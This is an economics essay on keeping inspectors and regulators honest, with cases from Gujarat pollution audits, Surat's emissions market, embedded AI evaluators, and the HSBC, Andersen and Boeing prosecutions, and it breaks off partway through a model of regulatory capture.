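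High pay achieves nothing if nobody checks the inspectors, because q is then zero. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, who found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Checking the inspectors adds another guardian to Hurwicz's chain, but that guardian needn't recheck everything. In the market, a second inspector could re-examine a random quarter of the reports the first one cleared.

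### Rewards, and the extortion they invite

The operator could instead pay inspectors a reward r for each false report they prove. An inspector who takes a bribe then gives up that reward, so the condition becomes r + q × L ≥ f. The $900 bonus in the inspection game was enough to make an inspector look, but it is far smaller than a $50,000 bribe. If the reward is the full $100,000, no seller can outbid it, and the job no longer has to be worth more than any other. Becker and Stigler went further and suggested letting private enforcers compete to catch offenders and keep the fines.

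Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons why states usually don't do this. Private enforcers might waste effort racing one another to the same offenders. None of them would receive the full benefit of building something like a fingerprint database. And catching offenders may require force, which states prefer to keep to themselves.

In the market, extortion is a bigger danger than bribery. An inspector who earns $100,000 for proving a report false can threaten to fabricate proof against an honest seller, who would also pay up to $100,000 to avoid that. Suppose inspectors check 10% of sellers and demand $50,000 from each one they check. Liars and honest sellers then both expect to lose $5,000, but liars still gain $10,000 from lying. Extortion on this scale therefore removes the penalty for lying, which bribery only halved.

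A reward for convictions therefore works best when inspectors can hide evidence but can't forge it. If the operator convicts only on a courier's record, which the seller can also see, an inspector has little to threaten an honest seller with. If it convicts on the inspector's word, a large reward is dangerous. The operator should at least let sellers appeal to someone who gets no share of the fine, and it should punish inspectors who frame people more severely than those who take bribes.

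Removing bribes can also make inspectors idle. In Mookherjee and Png's model, the inspector decides how hard to look for pollution, and the hope of a bribe is one reason to look. An inspector on a flat salary who can't take bribes may stop looking. Mookherjee and Png still conclude that the authority should eliminate bribery and reward detection directly, because bribes are an inefficient way to motivate inspectors.

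### Making collusion unprofitable

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole asked which private deals a supervisor and a worker would still find worth making under a given contract with the owner. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence about the worker, which he can conceal but not fabricate, and the two will make any secret deal that benefits both. The owner can prevent these deals by paying the supervisor at least as much for producing the evidence as the worker would pay to suppress it.

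Tirole showed that, in his model, an owner loses nothing by considering only contracts that give an inspector and the person inspected no reason to make a secret deal. If a contract would lead them to make one, the owner can write the result of that deal into the contract instead. The revelation principle uses similar reasoning. If participants would lie under some set of rules, a mediator can apply those lies on their behalf, so they have no reason to lie to the mediator.

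This reasoning suggests remedies that don't require larger rewards. Secret payments are awkward to make, and a middleman, for example, may take some of the money before it reaches the inspector. If only $60,000 of a $100,000 bribe reaches him, a $60,000 reward is enough to make him report. An operator can make side deals harder by assigning inspectors at random, moving them often and forbidding them to take jobs with sellers they have inspected. But a seller and an inspector who expect to meet again can trade favours without any payment.

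The operator can also reduce the bribes sellers would offer by lowering the fine and inspecting more often. With 20% detection, a $50,000 fine deters false reports as well as a $100,000 fine does with 10% detection. The largest bribe a seller would offer then falls to $50,000, and the inspector's job needs to be worth only $200,000 more than the alternative. The operator has to pay for twice as many inspections, so whether this is cheaper depends on what an inspection costs and how many inspectors the operator employs.

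### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence on how auditors respond to such changes. Since 1996 it has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid for the report. The state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, could withdraw auditors' certification for false reports, so L may have been large. But the board hardly reviewed the audits, which kept q close to zero.

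Plants and auditors told Duflo and her colleagues that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. The researchers estimated that a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees for textile plants, which made up most of the sample. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers and the Board tried a different system on a random half of 473 plants. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

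Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but rechecks showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% between three quarters of the limit and the full limit, compared with 19% of the recheck readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

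Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher pollution for plants under the new rules. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the whole improvement. The auditors already knew how to measure pollution, and the new rules gave them a financial reason to report it.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread). This figure is less certain than the one for false reports because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system heavily influence it. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimated reduction to 0.11.

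Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The Board's penalties probably explain this, because plants slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The Board took its most severe actions, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, in less than 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

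Duflo and her colleagues can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, rechecks and accuracy bonuses, because they introduced all four as a package and had too few plants to test each one alone. They have some weaker evidence about the bonuses, since auditors under the new system reported sharply higher pollution at the start of the second year, just when the bonuses began.

The higher fee seems a less likely explanation. Auditors received on average 21,000 rupees more than plants under the old system paid, but taking the measurements properly added an estimated 26,000 rupees to the costs of an auditor who had previously skipped them. Few auditors can therefore have been earning the kind of premium that Becker and Stigler had in mind.

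The parts also depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with rechecks. Random assignment without rechecks would let an auditor take the fee and invent the numbers. An operator that copied only one part might therefore get much less than a proportional share of the benefit. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and her colleagues warn that the people doing the rechecks could eventually collude with the auditors.

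### Taking the inspector out of the calculation

Some of the same researchers later worked with the Board on a system that depended much less on honesty. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) studied 318 large coal-burning plants around Surat. The Board required all of them to install monitors that measured particle emissions continuously. It then randomly assigned 162 plants to a permit market and left the other 156 under the old rules.

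Plants in the market needed one permit for every kilogram they emitted over a period of four to six weeks. They received most permits free and could buy more or sell those they didn't need. A plant that ended a period without enough permits paid 200 rupees for each kilogram they didn't cover, twice the maximum permit price.

The plants had to post deposits, which for most were 200,000 rupees. The Board deducted any fine from a plant's deposit, and the plant then had to top it up. Two plants fell short of permits in the first period. One paid its fine and topped up its deposit. The other had not posted a deposit, so the Board ordered it to close. It reopened two weeks later, after posting the deposit and paying a fine of 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost.

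That fine was also more than three times the usual deposit. The deposit gave the Board quick access to some money, but the power to shut a plant let it collect the rest. The operator of the online market is in a weaker position because it can take only what an owner has deposited.

Plants held enough permits in 99% of cases, counting each plant in each period as one case. That rate includes extra permits the Board granted to plants that had high estimated emissions even though they were closed after a Covid lockdown. Without those permits, the rate was 97%. Before the market began, only 66% of the same plants met the old standard.

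However, the two rates measure different things. The old standard limited the concentration of particles in the smoke, whereas a plant in the market could comply by buying permits without reducing its emissions. Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than the 156 other plants, which is better evidence that the system worked.

An earlier randomised trial tested one part of this package, the monitors, and found that they had no effect on emissions by themselves. The regulations let the Board penalise a plant only on the basis of samples taken in person, so the monitors gave it better information that it couldn't use for fines. For the market plants, the Board used the readings for penalties, required deposits, set fines by formula and allowed trading, all at once. It also lowered the cap on total emissions from 280 tons a month to 170. Nobody can tell from the market experiment how much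 each change contributed.

Greenstone and colleagues attribute the high compliance to prompt early fines and to a formula that left officials no discretion over them. A formula also helps prevent bribery, since there is no reason to bribe an official who can't reduce the fine. Plants couldn't gain by switching off their monitors either, because the rules replaced missing readings with estimates that became more punitive as more data went missing. The people who calibrate the monitors or grant exceptions could still be corrupt, but their decisions are fewer and easier to review than thousands of inspections.

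### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, and the questions from Gujarat apply here too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

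In each case the company chose its evaluators, much as plants did under Gujarat's old system. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes an agreement that gives OpenAI more control than that. OpenAI must approve each staff member Transluce sends for the six-week pilot. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

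Payment arrangements vary. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only the costs of computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better. Such funding would be close to the central pool in Gujarat. In its October announcement, Anthropic also said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

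An evaluator that refuses payment still has a conflict of interest, because access is valuable too. Privileged access lets an evaluator do research that few others can, and helps it attract staff and attention. Becker and Stigler wanted inspectors to have jobs worth keeping, but they assumed that the employer who relied on the inspection could fire them. Here the inspected company can withdraw access, so an evaluator has more reason to avoid offending the company when that access is more valuable.

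A company could also offer to buy an evaluator. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator that might later sell itself to the company has a reason to please it.

The companies also have some control over what the public can read. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

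In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

METR had the right to disclose that these redactions had happened and whether they affected its findings, and it did. This protects readers by letting them know that they are missing important evidence. They still can't check whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

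Redaction had been much less of a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Perhaps evaluators who see more must leave more out of their reports, though the two assessments also addressed different questions.

OpenAI's terms similarly limit what outside evaluators can publish. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can also ask Apollo Research to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's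 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. People other than OpenAI's managers can then see whether a redaction hides a serious problem, but the committee is still part of the organisation being assessed. A closer equivalent of Gujarat's rechecks would be for a second evaluator, chosen and paid by somebody else, to examine the unredacted evidence behind a random sample of the first evaluator's conclusions.

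The amount of access is also in dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to those they evaluate, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

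The last of these objections seems the strongest. METR's willingness to publicise Anthropic's redactions is evidence that it doesn't simply protect the company, and it could hire more people. But it can't fine Anthropic or order it to stop training a model, and Anthropic can turn it away, which a bank can't do to its supervisor. For now, these evaluators can warn the public and the companies' boards, but someone else has to impose any penalty.

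## Checking that the largest participants can be punished

Even when an honest inspector reports a breach, the enforcer may decide not to punish it. Large participants benefit most from this, because punishing them can hurt the enforcer or the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose one owner's agents in the market bring in 40% of the operator's fees. The rules require the operator to expel owners for false reports, but expelling this one would cost the operator $5 million and preserve deterrence worth only $2 million.

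### Why a large participant can ignore a threat

Game theorists treat this as a two-stage game in which the owner decides whether to cheat and the operator, if it catches the owner, then decides whether to carry out its threat of expulsion. Game theorists solve it by starting with the last decision. Expelling the owner after a false report would leave the operator $3 million worse off, so the operator lets the owner stay. The owner can work this out beforehand and ignore the threat.

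Suppose the owner expects $3 million of future profit from the market. If a detected false report would lead to expulsion and the loss of the $100,000 deposit, then with 5% detection the expected penalty is $155,000, more than fifteen times the $10,000 gain. But if the operator will never expel this owner, only the deposit is at risk, and the expected penalty is the usual $5,000. The owner is then no easier to deter than a participant with only a deposit to lose.

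The $2 million already includes the effect of leniency encouraging other owners to break the rules. That effect may be fairly small, because an owner who brings in 1% of the fees can see that the operator wouldn't hesitate to expel them.

A threat of expulsion can still deter the owner if the owner thinks the operator might carry it out. A one-in-thirty chance that the operator would expel the owner after catching a false report is enough to deter a single one. If the owner's agents file 100 false reports at once, the owner gains $1 million. The operator will almost certainly catch at least one, but the chance that it then expels the owner has to be about 30% to deter the scheme. An enforcer that occasionally punishes a large participant severely may therefore prevent its minor breaches but not its most profitable ones.

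Two phrases from banking describe different versions of the problem. A bank is "too big to fail" when the government covers its losses because its collapse would harm others. A company is "too big to jail" when prosecutors treat it leniently for the same reason. Either can happen without the other, since a bank that needs a rescue may have committed no crime, and a company that escapes prosecution may be making large profits.

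### HSBC's 2012 agreement

American officials faced this choice in 2012 with HSBC, a London-based bank. *Too Big to Jail* (2016), by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, sets out what the bank admitted. Drug traffickers, including Mexico's Sinaloa cartel, laundered at least $881 million through its American subsidiary. The subsidiary had put Mexico in its lowest risk category and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican bank. Other parts of the group had processed about $660 million of prohibited transactions for customers in countries under American sanctions, such as Iran and Sudan. These parts of the group removed identifying details from payment messages so that American banks' filters wouldn't block the payments.

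HSBC paid about $1.92 billion and entered a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge, suspend it, and drop it if the company keeps to the terms. Prosecutors charged none of HSBC's employees.

One analyst put the payment at about five weeks of HSBC's income, which suggests that the bank could easily afford it. But the deterrence condition depends on what the bank gained from its crimes. *The Rise of Bank Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2016) reports that Standard Chartered, another London-based bank, made almost $7 billion in pre-tax profit from illegal transactions for Iranian clients and paid $674 million in penalties. On those figures, the penalty was less than a tenth of the gain, so even certain detection wouldn't have deterred the bank.

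The Republican staff obtained Treasury emails about the HSBC negotiations. In September 2012, the Justice Department's money-laundering section recommended seeking a guilty plea. The agency that licenses national banks said a conviction would force it to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking HSBC's American charter. Britain's financial regulator replied that even the threat of revocation could cause a global financial disaster. George Osborne, the British finance minister, sent a similar warning to the head of the Federal Reserve.

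The Justice Department also asked the Treasury how a prosecution would affect the financial system. The Treasury said it couldn't offer a meaningful assessment, so the most alarming forecasts came from British officials, who also considered the proposed penalties excessive. An enforcer that relies on such forecasts needs one from someone with no stake in the outcome.

In November, Attorney General Eric Holder made HSBC a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a deferred prosecution agreement, with a deadline one week away. HSBC negotiated for another month and won better terms. Under the draft, executives with a failing compliance score would have lost their whole bonus for the year. In the final version, only senior executives could lose it, and the loss was no longer automatic.

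The staff report is a partisan document that the committee never adopted, and the emails came from the Treasury, not from the prosecutors who made the decision. But Holder himself told senators in March 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute, though two months later he told the House that banks were "not too big to jail".

According to Garrett, several years into the agreement HSBC's monitor still found the bank's compliance far from adequate and reported outright resistance to reform. Prosecutors nevertheless let the agreement expire in 2017 and dropped the charge.

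Prosecutors and regulators may have had more room to be severe with HSBC than they thought. The regulators feared that the bank would lose its charter, which a conviction would have made possible but not automatic. In 2014, BNP Paribas and Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to American charges and stayed in business, although BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion in total. These cases don't prove that HSBC would have survived a conviction, but they suggest that prosecutors and regulators could have planned for one together.

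### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Ten years earlier, American prosecutors had carried out such a threat against Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms. Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) describes how the firm came under investigation for destroying Enron documents and how its plea negotiations with the Justice Department broke down. Prosecutors then charged the firm with obstruction of justice, and a jury convicted it in 2002.

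Andersen all but disappeared. Baker (2019), in *Prosecuting in the Shadows*, puts the loss at some 85,000 jobs. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction because the jury instructions had misstated the law, as O'Connell and Patry explain in *Andersen v. U.S.*, but by then it was too late to save the firm. Baker cites Garrett's argument that the criticism after the collapse helped push prosecutors towards deferred prosecution agreements, which they had barely used before 2001.

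Prosecutors had some reason to be severe, because earlier settlements hadn't kept Andersen out of trouble. Fortune (2002) reported that the firm had paid $110 million over its audits of the appliance maker Sunbeam and $220 million to shareholders of Waste Management.

It is also unclear how much of the damage the charge did. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* quotes the law professor Samuel Buell, who thinks Enron had already badly damaged the firm. He points out that BP and Siemens survived criminal convictions. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, examined convictions from 2001 to 2010 and found that none had caused a publicly traded company to fail.

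Andersen was a partnership, so it falls outside the group Markoff studied. Prosecutors also choose whom to charge, and they may have spared the companies most likely to collapse. His finding is good evidence that a conviction doesn't usually destroy a company. It is weaker evidence about an auditor, whose clients pay for a signature that investors trust, or a bank, whose depositors can withdraw their money in a day.

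### Boeing's broken agreement

A deferred prosecution agreement is meant to deter further misconduct by letting prosecutors revive the charge. Boeing's case shows how prosecutors treated a large company that broke its agreement.

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and deferred the prosecution the same day. The department alleged that two Boeing employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about flight-control software on the 737 Max. Two crashes involving that software had killed 346 people.

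In May 2024, prosecutors determined that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. AVweb's *Boeing Plea Deal Brings Defense Contract Scrutiny* gives the terms as a $243.6 million fine and $455 million for safety programmes. The government would also have selected an independent monitor. In December, Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement.

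In May 2025, under a new administration, the department signed a non-prosecution agreement instead and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Yamat and Stengle (2025), in *Boeing won't face a criminal conspiracy charge*, report that Boeing agreed to pay or invest $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant. O'Connor granted the dismissal that November, although he wrote that the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. He said he couldn't refuse merely because he disagreed with the government about the public interest.

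Some victims' families appealed. In March 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* that the law on victims' rights gave it no power to review the merits of the dismissal. The court refused a rehearing in May, and its decision took effect in June.

Boeing broke an agreement whose main threat was prosecution, yet it received no conviction and less outside supervision than the 2024 plea would have brought. The Justice Department can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement, but Boeing has some reason to doubt that the department would.

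Boeing's size may not explain all of this. The department argued that a jury might spare the company any further punishment. The breach concerned an inadequate compliance programme, not a second fraud, and O'Connor found no bad faith. The department said that the families of 110 victims either supported settling before trial or didn't oppose the deal, although nearly 100 other families opposed it.

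Still, the government depends on Boeing. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had 170,000 employees and earned 37% of its 2023 revenue from American government contracts. After Boeing paid $615 million in 2006 to settle earlier charges, the Air Force cited a "compelling national interest" in letting it keep competing for contracts. Barring Boeing would also hurt the government, much as expelling the large owner would hurt the market's operator.

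### How often large companies escape conviction

Most companies that face federal prosecutors don't get a deferred or non-prosecution agreement. Guilty pleas are far more common, but most of these agreements involve public corporations, according to The New Rambler's *How Should Prosecutors Punish Corporate Criminals?*, a review of a book by Garrett. Public Citizen's *FY 2024 Enforcement Report* (2025) reports that about 16% of corporate defendants received leniency agreements under President Biden, compared with 24% in President Trump's first term.

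Small companies therefore tend to plead guilty, while large ones have a better chance of avoiding a guilty plea. The two-stage game predicts this pattern, but it could also arise because large companies have better lawyers and more evidence to trade for leniency.

Fines are often small compared with the value of the companies that pay them. Garrett found that almost half of the agreements from 2001 to 2012 included no criminal fine. Among public companies that prosecutors pursued in those years, fines averaged 0.04% of market value, or $20 million for a company worth $50 billion.

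Repeat offenders can receive surprisingly light penalties. The Swiss bank UBS signed agreements with prosecutors in 2009, 2011 and 2012, and a subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013. In 2015, prosecutors said that UBS had broken the 2012 agreement by manipulating currency markets, and fined it $203 million. Garrett notes that other banks agreed to pay far more over the same currency scandal.

Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* counted 38 companies that faced new federal criminal cases after receiving a leniency agreement. Of these, 24 received at least one more agreement, and 25 pleaded guilty to a later crime (some did both). Prosecutors sometimes refuse further leniency, but a company can reasonably hope for another agreement.

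The risk also depends on who is in office. Garrett's *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (2020) reports that corporate penalties fell from $14.15 billion in the last 20 months of the Obama administration to $3.4 billion in the first 20 months of the Trump administration, excluding inherited cases. Very large cases can swing such totals. But enforcement against foreign bribery held steady, and Garrett thinks this was partly because a dedicated unit with its own prosecutors handled it.

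### What a rescue is worth to a large bank

Rescues weaken a different penalty, the higher interest rate that lenders should charge a bank that takes large risks, because they could lose their money. If lenders expect the government to rescue the bank, they charge less. Economists call the difference an implicit subsidy, because the government provides it without promising to.

One way to estimate the subsidy is to compare what large and small banks pay to borrow, after adjusting for risk. If a large bank owes investors $500 billion and pays 4%, while an equally risky smaller bank pays 4.2%, the subsidy is 0.2% of $500 billion, or $1 billion a year. Another method uses credit ratings. Some agencies rate a bank both on its own strength and with the help they expect from the government, and economists estimate how much interest the better rating saves. Both methods involve guesswork. For instance,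 large banks' bonds are easier to resell, which lowers their interest rates even without any prospect of a rescue.

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments required large banks to rely more on shareholders' money, plan for their own closure, and issue debt that regulators can cancel or turn into shares if the bank fails. Rating agencies then assumed less government support, and estimates of the subsidy banks receive from an expected rescue generally fell from their crisis peak. But the expectation of a rescue is also worth less when a bank is unlikely to need one, so the subsidy may have fallen only because banks became safer, even if governments are still unwilling to let them fail.

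Switzerland faced that choice in March 2023, when depositors were rapidly withdrawing money from Credit Suisse. The bank had a closure plan and plenty of debt that regulators could cancel. The authorities set the plan aside and arranged for UBS to buy the bank for about 3 billion francs. They cancelled about 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds, but holders of its other bonds lost nothing. The central bank lent heavily, and the government guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses. UBS later gave up the guarantee without using it.

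Credit Suisse's shareholders lost most of their investment, so this rescue was less generous than many in 2008. But officials avoided the procedure they had spent years preparing, and the merger left Switzerland with one very large bank instead of two, so lenders to UBS have good reason to expect help in the next crisis.

### The case for leniency

Prosecutors who spare a large company usually say they are protecting people who did nothing wrong. Rod Rosenstein, then deputy attorney general, said in 2018 that prosecutors should avoid penalties that "disproportionately punish innocent employees, shareholders, customers and other stakeholders". Most of Arthur Andersen's employees, for example, never worked on Enron.

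Enforcers can also offer leniency in exchange for information. The Justice Department gave non-prosecution agreements to Swiss banks that joined a disclosure programme and revealed which Americans they had helped to evade tax. Scores of banks took part and paid almost $1 billion in 2015. An enforcer that detects few breaches may gain more from such evidence than from another conviction.

Supporters of the agreements also value the compliance reforms that come with them. This argument is weaker, because Markoff found that many guilty pleas imposed compliance programmes too.

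Harm to innocent people can justify sparing a company that a conviction would destroy. But a company that expects this leniency has less reason to obey the law and more reason to make itself hard to replace. The same harm can't justify sparing the managers who broke the law, because systemic risk attaches to institutions, not individuals, as *Too big to fail, too big to jail* notes in its analysis of the HSBC case.

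### Making the punishment credible

The enforcer can try to reduce the damage a punishment does, or choose a less damaging one. The main remedies make different threats believable.

| Remedy | What it makes credible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size limits | Expelling or closing any one participant | Several smaller ones can fail together |
| Resolution plans | Closing a failing firm while its essential services continue | Officials may abandon the plan in a panic |
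| Loss-absorbing debt | Making investors pay for a failure | Officials may fear that the losses will spread |
| Punishing individuals | Prison, bans and loss of pay | It is hard to prove who was responsible |
| Ready substitutes | Suspending a participant that others rely on | Spare capacity costs money |

In the market, a size limit works if it keeps the operator's cost of expelling any owner below $2 million. If that cost is proportional to an owner's share of the fees, the operator can credibly threaten to expel anyone with less than 16%. A limit might be unnecessary if other sellers could readily replace the expelled owner. If they took over 70% of that owner's trade, the operator would lose only $1.5 million and would do better to carry out its threat.

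The operator could also require larger deposits from larger owners. It wouldn't lose any fees by confiscating a deposit unless the owner left in protest, so this threat is easier to believe than expulsion. Loss-absorbing debt and resolution plans deal mainly with bank failure, so they do little to deter a profitable bank from laundering money, though a good plan would make it less dangerous to revoke the bank's charter.

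Prosecutors seldom punish individuals, although this looks like the cheapest remedy. Garrett found that they charged individuals in only 134 of 497 cases with deferred or non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2018. At banks and other financial firms, the people they charged were typically junior. In 2015, the Justice Department told its prosecutors to focus on individuals, but Garrett found that this made no visible difference (*Declining Corporate Prosecutions*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019). In a large company, the person who signs a false report may not know that it is false, and the person who knows may have put nothing in writing. An enforcer can reduce this problem by making a named manager responsible for each important duty before anything goes wrong.

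Another option is to let someone who loses nothing when a participant is punished decide whether to impose the punishment. The market's operator could let an outside panel, whose pay doesn't depend on fees, decide on expulsions. The panel would need the final say, unlike O'Connor, who thought the Boeing deal inadequate but had no power to stop it.

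## Checking whether participants can capture the regulator

A participant who can't escape punishment may still be able to change what counts as an offence. When a seller in the market bribes an inspector, one false report goes unpunished. But if sellers persuade the operator to count dispatched parcels as delivered, thousands of reports that used to be false become acceptable, and even an honest inspector can't punish them.

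Regulatory capture occurs when officials make or apply rules in the regulated industry's interest and against the public's. It often involves no crime, so it is harder to prove than a bribe. It is also easy to allege, because almost every rule benefits somebody.

### Why one firm can defeat a million users

Suppose the dispatch rule is worth $3 million to one large firm that sells through the market, because it would no longer have to compensate buyers for lost parcels. The rule would cost a million users $5 each, or $5 million in total. A $1 million campaign would raise the chance that the operator adopts the rule by 50 percentage points. The firm's expected gain from the campaign is $1.5 million, which is $500,000 more than the campaign costs.

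Each user expects to lose $2.50 because of the campaign. Suppose the users could cancel its effect with a $1 million campaign of their own. As a group they should do it, since they would save $2.5 million. But no single user will spend $1 million to save $2.50, and if 100,000 of them shared the cost, each would pay $10. The contributors don't break even until 400,000 people have joined, and even then each would do better by letting the others pay. Most users won't even read the proposal, because reading it would take more than $2.50 worth of their time.

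The economist Mancur Olson turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory of collective action in the 1960s. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1988) restate his argument that the smaller the group, the more each member has at stake and the stronger the incentive to influence the rules. A small group can also see who hasn't paid. If ten equal firms shared the $3 million, each would expect to gain $150,000 from the campaign, so at least seven would have to contribute, which they could arrange in one meeting.

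### Industries that want to be regulated

According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from Olson the conclusion that compact groups of producers organise more successfully than consumers do. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Governments can tax, forbid and compel, which no company can do. Political parties need votes and resources, and an industry that wants to use these powers can offer both.

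George Stigler expected powerful industries to seek protection from new competitors more often than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railways. States tended to allow heavier trucks where more farmers owned them, where the roads were better, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel ones. This is modest support for the theory, and the link with good roads can also be explained without capture,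 since heavy trucks damage bad roads.

Texas and Louisiana provide more direct evidence of railway influence. They set a load limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Even so, an assessment in ProMarket fifty years later put overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses, since a few well-chosen cases can't show how regulation works "as a rule".

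### Peltzman's balancing regulator

If industries simply bought the rules they wanted, a regulated industry would charge the same price as a monopolist. Sam Peltzman's 1976 model explains why it usually can't. His regulator chooses a price p to maximise political support, M(p, π), which falls as the price rises and grows with the industry's profit, π. At the best price for the regulator, a small increase would gain exactly as much support from the industry as it would lose among consumers:

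M_π × (dπ/dp) = −M_p.

Here M_π is the support gained from an extra dollar of profit, and M_p, which is negative, is the change in support from an extra dollar on the price. Both sides of the equation are positive, so profit must still be rising at the price the regulator chooses. That price is therefore below the monopoly price, where profit stops rising.

For example, suppose a firm makes a product for $20 and can sell 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. A monopolist would charge $60 and make $1,600. If the regulator gains one unit of support for each dollar of profit and loses 20 units for each dollar added to the price, it sets the price at $50, and the firm makes $1,500. The firm loses only $100 because profit changes little near its peak. A regulator that mostly favours industry can therefore cut the price noticeably at little cost to the firm, so such a cut doesn't prove that the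 regulator is independent.

### An agency that hides what it knows

Peltzman's regulator is a single decision-maker. Laffont and Tirole (1991) divide the job between Congress, which sets the rules, and an agency that knows more about the firm. The agency sometimes finds proof that the firm's costs are low, which it can hide but can't forge. If the agency hides the proof, Congress pays the firm as though its costs might be high, and the firm keeps the difference.

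Let R be what the firm gains from concealment, and x the extra pay that the agency receives for handing over the proof. Like a bribe to an inspector, a favour loses value on the way, so suppose the firm must spend k dollars to give officials a benefit worth $1. Congress prevents the deal if

k × x ≥ R, or x ≥ R / k.

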